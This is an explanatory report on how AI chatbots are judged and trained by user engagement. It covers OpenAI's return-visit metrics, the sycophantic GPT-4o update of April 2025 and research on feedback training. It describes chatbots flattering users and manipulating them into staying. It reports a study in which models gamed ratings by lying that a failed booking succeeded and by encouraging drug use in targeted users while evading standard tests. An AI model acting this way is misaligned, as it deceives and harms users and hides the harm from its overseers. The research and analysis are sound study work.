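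Usage data can also miss a benefit. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) reports on 7,200 students whose instructors designed AI tools for their own courses. The students learned more, but their recorded course activity and course ratings did not change. A funder who saw only activity records and satisfaction scores would have concluded that the tools had no effect.

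### Watch time and AI risk

Schools can measure results with tests, but nobody has a way to test whether a video has made a catastrophe less likely. 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that advises people on careers that address major global problems, began making long films about the risks of AI in 2025. It published a review of the first two on December 24 that year. The more popular one, about a scenario called AI 2027, had 8.9 million views and 1.4 million hours of watch time. It cost about $160,000 including staff time, or $0.11 per hour watched. The other cost $0.39 per hour watched.

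80,000 Hours then asked how an hour of watching compares with an hour of reading its website. Viewers are less likely than readers to be the people it most wants to reach, and they probably concentrate less, but they are less likely to have found its work another way. It estimated that a watch hour is worth between a third and a three-hundredth of a reading hour, so the first film cost between $0.33 and $33 for the equivalent of an hour's reading. Even $33 compared well with other programs that 80,000 Hours considers worthwhile, so it could decide to continue without a more precise estimate.

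That comparison equates one output with another, but it doesn't establish what an hour of reading achieves. 80,000 Hours also admitted that it lacked good data on who was watching or whether the films changed anyone's behavior. When a reader from an animal charity evaluator asked what the team was evaluating for, the review's author replied that the team had no end metric yet, "so we don't know how much impact we're having".

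Manifund, which funds AI safety projects, has tried to build the quality of the viewing into the measure. Chen and Abramovitch, in *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?* (2025), rank channels by quality-adjusted viewer-minutes per dollar:

quality-adjusted minutes = views × video length × share watched × Qa × Qf × Qm

Qa measures how important the audience is. A random person scores 1, and values normally range from 0.1 to 100. Qf measures how well the video conveys something important, compared with the average video by Robert Miles, a well-known maker of AI safety videos. It normally ranges from 0.01 to 10. Qm measures how closely the message matches what the funder wants to say, from −1 to 1. A negative Qm lets the formula count a popular but misleading video as harmful, which raw watch time cannot do.

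The adjustments can easily affect the result more than the number of minutes watched. Within the normal ranges, Qa × Qf can range from 0.001 to 1,000, so two judgments by the person filling in the spreadsheet can make a minute of one video count a million times as much as a minute of another. Chen and Abramovitch published the spreadsheet so that others could substitute their own values, and they call Qm perhaps the most subjective of the three. The formula also treats one minute from each of 1,000 people as equal to 1,000 minutes from one person, although someone who has watched for almost 17 hours is much more likely to change careers.

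The parts that could be counted had problems too. One creator replied that the ranking had understated the viewing time of his short videos by a factor of ten and overstated their cost. With his corrections, his score rose from 18 quality-adjusted minutes per dollar to 389. He also objected that the weights rated his channel's content 60 times worse than Miles's, even though his second most watched video was an interview with Miles.

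Chen and Abramovitch said they began with communications, and YouTube in particular, because those figures were easiest to get. They hoped to develop a unit like those that global health charities use, such as the cost of preventing the loss of a year of healthy life. Unlike a year of healthy life, a minute of viewing is valuable only if it leads to something else. They described their ranking as a first attempt in a field that rarely compares costs, and did not think it should cause large shifts in funding. It can still help a funder notice that one channel spends far more than another to reach a similar audience.

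Reporting outputs is defensible for these films by Ebrahim and Rangan's reasoning, because the link between a video and a safer world is uncertain, the filmmakers control very little of it, and following viewers for years would be expensive. 80,000 Hours could easily produce an impact figure by assuming a rate at which views lead people to take up work on AI safety. At one in 10,000 views, the first film would have created 890 careers at about $180 each. At one in a million, it would have created about nine, at roughly $18,000 each. 80,000 Hours has no data to choose between those rates, and a donor would learn less from either figure than from the 1.4 million hours of watch time and an admission that nobody knows what effect those hours had.

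## How did OpenAI come to judge ChatGPT by whether users return?

80,000 Hours counted watch time because it had no measure closer to its goal. OpenAI began in December 2015 as a nonprofit research company with no product and no users, so it didn't have even a measure like that. In a press release reprinted in *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015), the founders said they wanted to advance AI "in the way that is most likely to benefit humanity as a whole", free of any need to earn a financial return. They also wanted AI to be "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely". Wide access, within the limits of safety, was therefore part of the mission from the start.

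For the next seven years, OpenAI staff judged their work largely by whether demonstrations such as the image generator DALL-E impressed people, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, who interviewed more than 40 current and former employees for The New York Times. Impressing people was also a proxy for benefiting humanity, and no better a one than return visits, but it gave staff no reason to try to bring the same person back the next day.

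OpenAI needed money before it had a popular product. In 2019, it expected to spend billions of dollars on computing and staff, so it set up a company that could pay investors a capped return.

A year later, some employees saw the risks of a chatbot that depended on return visits. Replika, an app for creating AI friends, ran on OpenAI's technology, and its use boomed during the pandemic. Some users came to rely on their companions to cope with depression or suicidal thoughts. Gretchen Krueger, a policy researcher at OpenAI, tested the underlying model with questions about eating disorders and suicide and found that it sometimes gave disturbing, detailed guidance. Other employees argued that adults should be free to do as they liked. OpenAI and Replika eventually parted ways. Krueger later told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that training chatbots to keep people coming back carried risks, and that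 some of the harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen".

### The first usage figures

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 as a research preview. Its board, which was responsible for the nonprofit's mission, apparently had no say in the launch. Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies* (2026) reports court testimony by Helen Toner, who said management routinely left directors uninformed about major developments. Toner was on the board that fired chief executive Sam Altman in 2023, so she isn't a neutral witness. But if she is right, the directors could hardly have decided before the launch how to tell whether ChatGPT was serving the mission.

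Nick Turley had joined OpenAI a few months before ChatGPT's launch to help develop products that would make money. He had worked at the file storage company Dropbox and the grocery delivery company Instacart and was used to improving a product while people were using it. In early 2023 OpenAI hired an audience measurement firm, which it later bought, to track how often people used ChatGPT each hour, day, week and month.

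"This was controversial at the time," Turley told Hill and Valentino-DeVries. He recalled colleagues asking why it would matter "if people use the thing or not". Turley spoke on the record, but this is one person's memory of the argument, and he was on the side that won.

His colleagues' question had a good answer, because a team can't fix a product without knowing where people give up on it. Turley's account doesn't mention anyone proposing another way to measure whether ChatGPT had helped its users. The disagreement he describes was over whether usage mattered at all. Once the product team had settled that, people who cared more about the mission had no measure comparable to the team's usage number.

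By April 2025, the share of people who came back to ChatGPT daily or weekly had become an important measure of its success. Turley was then overseeing an update to GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model.

### The launch of April 2025

OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in less than a year. For the next one, engineers built many candidate versions and kept the few that scored highest on tests of intelligence and safety. They then ran A/B tests of these on a small number of users, and a candidate known internally as HH did best.

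HH also had to pass what staff called a "vibe check", in which experienced model designers talk to a new version and judge how it behaves. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published a week after the launch, explains why the company released HH despite some testers' doubts. This explanation can be compared with the newspaper's account, published more than six months later.

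| | OpenAI | Hill and Valentino-DeVries |
|---|---|---|
| Result of the A/B test | Users who tried the update seemed to like it | Users preferred HH and were more likely to return daily (four unnamed employees) |
| Testers' objection | Some felt that the model's behavior was "slightly off" | HH flattered users and was too eager to keep them talking (one unnamed member of the tone team) |
| Sycophancy | Nobody explicitly flagged it in hands-on testing | The tone team opened a channel on Slack, the company's messaging system, to discuss it (three unnamed employees) |
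| Reason for the launch | "Positive signals" from users who tried it | Performance metrics outweighed the tone team's view |

The two accounts agree on the main point, that managers went with favorable figures over an unfavorable expert opinion. OpenAI called this "the wrong call", so that part of the story doesn't depend on anonymous sources.

The claim that HH raised daily return visits depends on the accounts of four employees. OpenAI acknowledges only that it considers "usage patterns" in its A/B tests, along with ratings and users' choices between two answers. The four employees' matching accounts are reasonable evidence, especially since Turley confirms that the company tracked daily use. But nobody has published the size of the increase, and it isn't clear how much the increase influenced the decision compared with users liking the answers.

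OpenAI's account and the employees' are harder to reconcile on sycophancy. OpenAI says its testers were more worried about tone and style, while the employees describe a Slack channel devoted to sycophancy. Both could be true if staff discussed sycophancy on Slack but their concerns never reached the formal test results. OpenAI admits it had discussed the risk "for a while". The difference matters because a manager can more easily dismiss a feeling that something is off than a warning that the model flatters people.

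OpenAI described the choice as whether to withhold an update with good results "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers". Described that way, launching was the default, and the testers had to justify a delay. They also couldn't quantify their objection, because OpenAI's launch process had no test for sycophancy. Anthropic, a rival lab, had developed one in 2022. The safety tests that could stop a launch mostly covered harm by malicious users, which doesn't include flattery.

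The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. Altman announced that the update had improved "both intelligence and personality". Users complained at once. When one jokingly proposed a café serving soggy cereal, ChatGPT replied that the idea "has potential". Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the instructions ChatGPT receives before every conversation, and on Monday it began a rollback that took about a day.

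The rollback suggests that OpenAI did not simply do whatever raised its numbers. The company withdrew the new version within days of its release, even though it had won its A/B test. Neither account includes usage figures for that weekend, so outsiders can't tell whether managers acted while usage was rising or because it was falling. The loudest complaints came from people who posted publicly about ChatGPT, who may not have been typical users.

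The rollback also went back only one version, to GG, from late March, which OpenAI described as having "more balanced responses". Yet Altman had written that "the last couple of" updates made ChatGPT too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI didn't want to go back further and lose GG's gains in math, science and coding. Hundreds of millions of people therefore kept using a model that Altman had criticized for a milder form of HH's flattery. OpenAI traced part of that flattery in HH to the way it had used thumbs-up ratings in training.

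### Code Orange and code red

In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o as ChatGPT's default model with GPT-5, which flattered people less and challenged delusional ideas more. Psychiatrists at Stanford and the nonprofit Common Sense Media found GPT-5 better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems. OpenAI's safety staff estimated from a sample of conversations that 0.07% of users, or 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania.

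Some users complained that GPT-5 was cold and that they had lost a friend. In mid-October Altman said OpenAI had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues" and would let the chatbot be friendlier again.

That month, Turley declared a "Code Orange" in a message to all employees. He wrote that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and that the new, safer ChatGPT wasn't connecting with users. The message linked to the memo with the goal of increasing daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. Four unnamed employees with access to the company's Slack provided the wording of the message. The newspaper also interviewed Turley, but none of the remarks it quotes from the interview are about Code Orange.

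If the employees quoted it accurately, the message is stronger evidence than the April launch that OpenAI judged ChatGPT by whether users returned. The launch was one decision that OpenAI regretted within days. Code Orange set a numerical target and a deadline for the whole company, and it treated weak engagement with a safer model as a problem. The message doesn't prove that anyone weakened a safeguard to reach the target. According to OpenAI, another update that October made ChatGPT better at recognizing users in distress.

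On December 1 Altman went further and declared a "code red". Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025) describes a memo that called for a "surge" to improve ChatGPT and delayed work on advertising and AI agents. The account of the memo comes from unnamed people, but OpenAI's chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, acknowledged the code red on stage a week later and said it would force the company to focus (Fortune, 2025).

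Schechner, Jin and Hagey (2025), in *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google*, present the memo as a choice between a group inside OpenAI that sought popularity with consumers and one that sought great research. Altman told staff to pause side projects such as the video generator Sora for eight weeks. He wanted them to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals", which include one-click ratings. An earlier shift toward those signals had helped make GPT-4o sycophantic. It had also raised daily active users on the company's internal dashboards by what one unnamed person who worked on the model called a "'wow' bump". The article cites no other source for that description and gives no figure for the increase.

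OpenAI cited usage again when it retired GPT-4o on February 13, 2026. Fortune (2026) reports the company's figure that 0.1% of ChatGPT users still used the model every day, and estimates that this meant about 100,000 people. That estimate implies 100 million daily users, which looks too low for a service with 800 million weekly users. If the percentage applied to weekly users, it would mean 800,000 people. The share was small partly because OpenAI had already made GPT-5 the default.

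OpenAI retired GPT-4o even though the model's remaining users were among ChatGPT's most devoted. One of them wrote that only GPT-4o "made me feel it" when it professed love. OpenAI pointed to how few of these users there were, but a company that cared only about return rates would have had some reason to keep the model for them. The retirement is therefore some evidence against the idea that OpenAI wanted attachment regardless of the consequences.

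### The missed billion

OpenAI's target of a billion users dates back to at least November 2024. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Hopes Apple Partnership Can Mark 1 Billion Users* summarizes a Financial Times interview in which OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, described the company's coming year "as a research lab serving millions" and hoped to reach billions. ChatGPT then had 250 million weekly users. To reach a billion, it had to quadruple in 13 months, or grow about 11% a month.

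ChatGPT grew toward a billion weekly users for most of 2025, reaching about 800 million by October. But the goal in the Code Orange memo was to raise daily users by 5%, and the same increase in weekly users would have brought ChatGPT to only 840 million by the end of the year. Turley's team may already have expected to miss the billion, or it may have cared more about how often existing users came back.

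On January 18, 2026, Friar (2026) wrote in *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* that weekly and daily active users "continue to produce all-time highs". She gave no figure for either and did not mention that ChatGPT had fallen short of OpenAI's own goal less than three weeks earlier. ChatGPT could have missed the goal and still set records, because a service that grows at all sets a new record every week.

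Soon afterward, Altman also told staff that ChatGPT was again growing by more than 10% a month, according to a CNBC story cited by The Decoder. At that rate, the 900 million weekly users that OpenAI reported in late February would have passed a billion in just over a month. It took about five months, which works out to average growth of roughly 2% a month. Altman may have been measuring something other than weekly users, or the faster growth may not have lasted.

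The shortfall became public in April. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report, based on unnamed sources, that ChatGPT had missed its target of a billion weekly users by the end of 2025, and that OpenAI had missed several monthly sales targets in 2026 as Anthropic gained ground in coding and business software.

Sources disagree slightly about the deadline. An AFP story in the Pakistani newspaper The Express Tribune, *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026), cited American media that put the expected date earlier in 2026. The end of 2025 is better supported. It fits the 2024 interview, and in July 2026 The Information gave the same date, using figures that OpenAI had shared with its staff. According to those figures, ChatGPT was close to a billion weekly users seven months after the deadline. Three days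 after that report, OpenAI announced a billion "active users" across all its products, including its programming tool Codex. This public milestone was easier to reach than the internal one, which counted only weekly users of ChatGPT.

### Belief in wide access

OpenAI's leaders could answer that they wanted a billion users because access was the mission. The 2015 press release supports them. A billion weekly users is also a target that someone who believed in access would choose, because the weekly count rises only when more people use the service.

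Daily active users are different:

average daily users = weekly users × average days of use per week / 7

Suppose 800 million people use ChatGPT each week, on an average of 3.5 days each. That makes 400 million daily users. A 5% increase would add 20 million, and ChatGPT could gain them without any new users if the average rose to about 3.7 days, which is one extra day per user every six weeks. Belief in access can explain the goal of a billion users, but not a goal that the company could meet by getting existing users to return more often.

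Turley's story also fits poorly with this explanation. If OpenAI's staff had understood its mission as getting AI to as many people as possible, they probably wouldn't have asked in 2023 why it mattered whether people used ChatGPT. Some researchers may have seen access as a goal for later, after they had built a safe and much more capable system. But the argument for counting users came from the product side, and the people who objected were closer to the original research lab.

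A court has considered a broader complaint about OpenAI's mission. Elon Musk, who gave OpenAI $38 million in its early years, accused Altman and Greg Brockman of turning it into a moneymaking business behind his back. KTVU's *Live updates* reports that in May 2026 an advisory jury sided with OpenAI, and that the judge adopted the verdict and dismissed Musk's claims. The verdict doesn't settle whether return visits were a sensible measure of success or whether the reporting on the April launch is accurate.

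### Competition

Competition has the most direct evidence, because both internal alarms mentioned rivals. Turley wrote of competitive pressure in October 2025, and Altman's code red followed gains by Google. The worry was older, as a court record shows. Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT future just revealed* describes a heavily redacted OpenAI strategy paper from late 2024, released in the US government's antitrust case against Google. The paper set out a plan to make ChatGPT a "super assistant" and people's "interface to the internet". A company with that ambition has good reason to care whether people open its product every day, because someone who uses two assistants will probably end up relying on one.

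Competition explains OpenAI's urgency in late 2025 better than it explains why the company began counting returning users. In early 2023, ChatGPT was a few months old and had hardly any rivals of comparable popularity. Turley wanted the figures because he was running a product, and he would probably have wanted them even without competitors.

Competition doesn't require a daily usage target either. Anthropic took business from OpenAI by selling to programmers and companies, and a company may pay a great deal for software that only a few of its employees use. OpenAI could have competed with Anthropic without measuring whether the average person used ChatGPT every day. The target makes more sense as a response to Google, which also competes to answer ordinary people's everyday questions.

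### The need for capital

Friar explained how usage is supposed to pay for research. Computing power produces better models, which attract users and bring in revenue to buy more computing power. She added that usage becomes more persistent as AI moves "from novelty to habit", and that this predictability supports long-term investment. By this argument, returning users are valuable because the company can plan around the income they bring, whether or not the habit is good for them.

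Her figures for the end of each year fit together closely.

| Year | Computing power (gigawatts) | Annualized revenue | Revenue per gigawatt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.2 | $2 billion | $10 billion |
| 2024 | 0.6 | $6 billion | $10 billion |
| 2025 | about 1.9 | more than $20 billion | about $10.5 billion |

Friar concluded that more computing power would have brought customers and revenue faster. But the figures would look the same if OpenAI had bought as much computing power as its revenue and investors allowed. Either way, a company that plans to triple its computing power every year needs a great deal of money, so missed growth targets are serious. Bloomberg reported that the shortfalls in users and sales had raised concern inside OpenAI about paying for its infrastructure.

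But OpenAI already needed billions in 2019, when it had no mass product and so wasn't counting users. Serving free users who return every day also costs money, so a company short of cash should prefer a revenue target. Altman's code red in late 2025 even delayed advertising, which would have earned something from those users. He was evidently willing to put off income to make ChatGPT more popular, perhaps because he expected popularity to bring in more money later.

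By the end of 2026, OpenAI was under more financial pressure. *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report that annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier. That was about 20% below internal expectations, which implies that OpenAI had expected about $62 billion. The company was also reportedly struggling to complete a $20 billion funding round and expected to burn $45 billion over the year.

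These figures come from unnamed sources, and annualized revenue is an informal measure that companies calculate in different ways. OpenAI said it was "rapidly growing" and that its annualized revenue from business customers had doubled in the third quarter. A person familiar with its finances told Forlini that the company had $130 billion on its balance sheet, enough to cover almost three years of losses at that rate. But OpenAI was planning to sell shares to the public in 2027 and would want revenue to be rising by then.

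Brockman's memo putting revenue ahead of weekly users went out in December, just as these problems were becoming public. The timing suggests that OpenAI's leaders stopped trusting the user count as a proxy for revenue when users kept arriving but revenue stopped growing. If they had wanted a billion users mainly to widen access, they would have had less reason to rank the count below revenue, since slow revenue doesn't make access less valuable. OpenAI's leaders could reply that only revenue can keep a free service running. Judging that reply would require seeing how OpenAI treats a project that helps many people who will never pay.

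## What happens when user approval is used to train a chatbot?

A broadcaster can use audience figures to choose between programs. A chatbot company can use approval figures in the same way, by comparing finished versions in an A/B test and launching the one users prefer, as OpenAI did in April 2025. But it can also use approval to shape the chatbot itself during training, as a reward signal, a score that makes the chatbot more likely to produce high-scoring answers.

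User approval shapes the product much more when it is used in training than when it is used in a launch review. In a launch review, staff choose from a handful of candidates and can talk to each one before deciding, but training involves scoring far more answers than staff could ever read.

### From a click to a changed model

Companies first train a base model to predict text, then fine-tune it on examples of good answers. Reinforcement learning comes next. When it relies on people's judgments, it usually works like this:

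1. Paid raters choose the better of two answers, or users click thumbs up or thumbs down.
2. Engineers train a second model, called a reward model, to predict those judgments, because people can't judge every answer.
3. The chatbot produces answers to a large set of prompts, and the reward model scores them.
4. The training algorithm adjusts the chatbot so that high-scoring answers become more likely and low-scoring ones less likely.
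5. Engineers repeat steps 3 and 4 many times.

This process can turn a slight preference among raters into a strong habit in the chatbot. Suppose raters compare honest answers with flattering ones and choose the flattering one 55% of the time. A standard reward model converts that preference into a score gap of ln(0.55 / 0.45), or about 0.2. A common form of training rewards high scores but penalizes the chatbot for moving away from its starting behavior. The best trade-off between the two is:

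new odds of flattery = old odds × e^(gap / β)

Here β is the strength of the penalty. If β is 0.1, training multiplies the odds of flattery by about 7.4. A chatbot that flattered users in 10% of its answers would then do so in 45%, even though the raters were almost evenly split. If 55% of them had preferred the honest answer, the same training would have cut flattery to about 1.5% of answers.

Training on approval therefore doesn't always produce sycophancy, the tendency to flatter or agree with users at the expense of accuracy or their interests. *Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) summarizes a formal analysis in which Shapira and colleagues found a similar condition: training amplifies agreement if the starting model's more agreeable answers already tend to earn higher rewards.

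Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) describes a 2023 study by Anthropic that used 266 common misconceptions, such as the belief that only volcanic activity forms mountains. Models trained to predict human preferences often favored a convincing answer that confirmed the mistake over a more accurate one.

*Via Negativa for AI Alignment* argues that no amount of preference data can solve the problem, because a choice between two answers leaves out too much of what the rater values. That seems too strong for factual questions. Raters who check the facts may start to prefer the honest answer, and training then favors that answer. The argument is more persuasive for advice about a marriage or a quarrel, where a rater has nothing to look up.

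### The thumbs-up signal of April 2025

OpenAI combines several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. How much weight each signal gets shapes the chatbot's behavior. The April 2025 update to GPT-4o added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

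An invented example shows how that could happen.

| | Honest answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| Primary signal | 8 | 6 |
| Thumbs signal | 6 | 9 |
| Combined score, thumbs weighted at 30% | 7.4 | 6.9 |
| Combined score, thumbs weighted at 50% | 7.0 | 7.5 |

Flattering answers score higher once the thumbs signal has more than 40% of the weight, even though neither signal has changed. A team could test the thumbs signal at 30%, find no problem, and then add another change that favors agreeable answers enough to make flattery score higher. This would fit OpenAI's remark that each change had looked beneficial by itself.

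OpenAI says a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, and a company that ignored those clicks would lose an easy way to find bad answers. But a thumbs-up can also reward an answer that was merely pleasant to read.

OpenAI called its explanation an "early assessment" and said only that the changes "may have played a part". The update also changed how ChatGPT used memory and fresher data, and OpenAI had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases. Another possible cause is the system message, the standing instructions a chatbot receives before each conversation. Georgetown Law cites Aidan McLaughlin, a model designer at OpenAI, as saying that the system message launched with the update had unintended effects.

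Georgetown Law is more confident than OpenAI that the feedback signal caused the problem, and calls the result reward hacking, which means raising a score in a way its designers didn't intend. The thumbs data probably contributed. To find out how much, OpenAI could retrain the same update without that data and compare the two versions. It has not published such a comparison or the weights it used.

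### Experiments with feedback training

Much of the older evidence has a similar weakness. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) calls this evidence mostly observational. Researchers had found that some kinds of sycophancy increased after training on human feedback, but they often couldn't tell whether the reward signal, the training algorithm or both had caused the increase.

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. Other language models played the users, so the researchers controlled the feedback and no real person was at risk.

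In one setting, the chatbot tried to book a ticket and the booking tool failed. The simulated users couldn't see the failure and tended to give bad ratings when they heard about it. After training, the chatbot often claimed that the booking had succeeded. In another setting, users who wanted to take drugs or steal gave good ratings to supportive answers, and the chatbot began to encourage them. The harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds of training.

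Not all real users would reward such answers, so the researchers repeated the second experiment with only 2% of users rewarding them. The chatbot still learned to encourage those users while continuing to give appropriate advice to the other 98%. At first, the susceptible users' background descriptions included hints that they were gullible or overly dependent, but the result held without those hints.

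This kind of targeting is hard to notice in an average. If harmful answers lowered well-being by a full standard deviation among 2% of users, the average for all users would fall by only 0.02 standard deviations. Williams and colleagues found that the model trained with 2% susceptible users scored no worse on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity than it had before training.

Attempts to prevent the behavior had mixed results. Adding ordinary safety training data did little, even when it made up as much as 75% of the total. Using another model to filter out harmful conversations often helped, but in the booking setting, the chatbot trained this way stopped lying about the booking and instead tried to talk users out of the trip.

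The researchers designed the simulated users to reward harmful answers, and the 2% figure is an assumption about how many people might do so. The experiment therefore can't show how common such users are or how often commercial chatbots exploit them. But it is strong evidence that approval rewards can cause sycophancy and worse, because the model behaved well until the researchers trained it on the ratings. The evidence that this happened to ChatGPT is weaker because it comes mainly from OpenAI's tentative account.

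Training a chatbot for user approval can also work against keeping people in a conversation. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a chatbot trained to earn "love" reactions from users. People often gave that reaction at the end of a conversation, and the chatbot began saying goodbye more often. In the most heavily trained version, the share of messages containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%, and the chatbot sometimes ended conversations for no reason.

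### Do people return to a flattering chatbot?

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) first measured how often chatbots take the user's side. The researchers gave 11 models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The community had judged the writer of every post to be in the wrong, but on average the models sided with the writer 51% of the time. The Reddit community can be wrong, but the researchers report that the finding held up against other human judgments.

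They then ran three experiments with a total of 2,405 people in the United States. Two of the experiments had appeared in their 2025 preprint of the same title. In the most realistic of the three, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their lives with GPT-4o for eight rounds. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of two versions. One had instructions to treat the person's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the other to treat them as the opposite.

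People who talked to the approving version felt about 25% more in the right than the other group and were 10% less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship. They also rated its answers 9% higher for quality, trusted it more, and said they were 13% more likely to use it again for similar questions.

The 13% increase is in how people rated their intention to return, which is the closest the study comes to a return rate. The average rating rose by about 0.6 points on a seven-point scale. The researchers didn't track whether anyone came back.

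The second version was biased too, because it condemned whatever the person had done. Someone might prefer approval to condemnation and still like balanced advice best. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral version, and explain that people often took neutral answers as approval. The experiment gives good evidence that a chatbot's approval makes people more willing to return than its disapproval does, but it can't show how much a company would lose by replacing flattery with tactful honesty.

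The experiments with imagined conflicts, which used dilemmas from the Reddit forum, show more clearly whether the approval harmed people. When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75% of those who had read a disapproving answer apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read an approving one. In the live experiment, the researchers deliberately asked about ambiguous conflicts, so some of the people who felt vindicated may have been right.

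The best evidence on whether flattery brings users back to a chatbot is OpenAI's A/B test from April 2025. According to four employees, users of the sycophantic candidate were more likely to come back daily. That candidate also differed from the existing version in other ways, and people may have returned because it was more useful for their work. The claim that sycophancy raises return rates is therefore plausible and has some support, but no published experiment described here has changed only the amount of flattery and then measured how many users came back.

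Companion apps provide more evidence about behavior, though the tactic studied is cruder. For *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) had GPT-4o play a user who chats briefly and then says goodbye. They did this 200 times on each of six apps and classified the replies.

| App | Replies that used emotional manipulation |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59% |
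| Talkie | 57% |
| Replika | 31% |
| Character.ai | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

The average was 37.4% without Flourish, a wellness app owned by a public benefit corporation. Typical replies suggested that the user was leaving too soon or that the chatbot would suffer if they left.

To see whether such replies work, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 people chat with a companion for 15 minutes and then say goodbye, randomly assigning which reply each person received. When the companion replied with an ordinary farewell, people stayed 16 seconds and sent 0.23 messages on average. When it wrote that it wanted to say "one more thing" before they left, they stayed 98 seconds and sent 3.6 messages.

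Curiosity accounted for much of the response to "one more thing", and anger helped explain the extra messages after more coercive replies. Enjoyment didn't explain why people stayed. The researchers also read 250 of the conversations that continued past the goodbye. In 75% of them, the person said again that they wanted to leave, and those protests would count as engagement if it were measured by the number of messages.

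In a final experiment, the same tactics also made people more likely to say they would quit the app. A company that judged a goodbye message by what users did in the next two minutes could therefore choose one that drives them away over the next month.

### Training for return visits

*Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes an effort by Chai Research, which runs the Chai app, to develop chatbots that "prioritize user engagement to enhance retention". The researchers considered ratings by paid workers too slow and expensive, so they looked for signs of engagement in the app's logs.

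They trained reward models on millions of examples from these logs. One predicted whether the user would continue the conversation. Another predicted whether the user would accept a reply without pressing the button for a new one, and a third combined the two. The chatbot then wrote four replies to each message, and the app sent the one the reward model scored highest. This method didn't change the chatbot itself, but the researchers described it as a first step toward reinforcement learning.

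Chai tested the three reward models on new users for 30 days. The table shows the change relative to a chatbot without a reward model.

| What the reward model predicted | Average conversation length | Users active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The conversation continues | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user doesn't ask for a new reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

Choosing replies that didn't lead users to ask for a new one barely lengthened conversations, but it raised retention about twice as much as choosing replies that kept people talking. Asking for a new reply is a kind of complaint, so many people may have returned because the chatbot gave them fewer bad answers. This is evidence against the idea that people return mainly because they are manipulated. But Chai measured only what people did in the app, so a reply that made a lonely person more dependent would have counted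 as a success.

The tests used real users and random assignment, but the paper gives only relative changes in retention, so a 30% increase could mean a rise from 10% of users to 13%, or from 2% to 2.6%. The paper also reads like an unfinished draft, with an "X" in place of several numbers.

At least one company has deliberately optimized a chatbot for return visits, and its own account is strong evidence of that. The evidence about OpenAI supports a narrower claim. OpenAI has confirmed that it used thumbs-up data in training and looked at usage patterns when it compared finished versions. It has not said in anything it has published that it used return visits as a reward signal. Choosing a version partly because users return to it still favors whatever brings them back, but the company is choosing among a few versions that engineers built for several purposes.

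Cheng and colleagues argue that developers have little incentive to curb sycophancy because it drives engagement. That may be true, but an incentive doesn't prove intent, and neither do manipulative replies when users say goodbye. Among the five apps where De Freitas and colleagues found such replies, Chai had the lowest rate, even though it had published its plan to maximize engagement two years earlier. On an app such as Character.ai, where users create the characters, a clingy reply may come from how a user wrote the character.

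### Heavier use and worse outcomes

Even if a company trains a chatbot to increase use, the extra use may not hurt anyone. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the full results of the month-long trial by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab.

The 981 people who finished the trial were told to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. The researchers randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive "engaging" voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice of topic, which made nine groups.

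People who spent more time with ChatGPT were lonelier at the end, socialized less, and showed more emotional dependence on the chatbot and more compulsive use, even after the researchers accounted for each person's earlier scores. But the researchers didn't randomly assign the amount of use beyond the daily minimum, so a selection effect is possible, as with Khan Academy's heavy users. People who were growing lonelier, perhaps after a breakup, may have turned to ChatGPT more, and accounting for earlier scores can't rule that out. For dependence and compulsive use, the earlier scores came from the end of the first week, so the comparison would also miss any effect of the first few days.

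Even "heavy" use was fairly light in this trial. The average was 5.3 minutes a day, and the heaviest user averaged just under 28 minutes. The results therefore provide little evidence about people who talk to a chatbot for hours.

Random assignment shows that design can affect how long people use a chatbot. People assigned to the text version averaged 4.35 minutes a day, and those assigned to the neutral voice averaged 5.56. Those assigned to the engaging voice averaged 6.16, about 40% more than with text.

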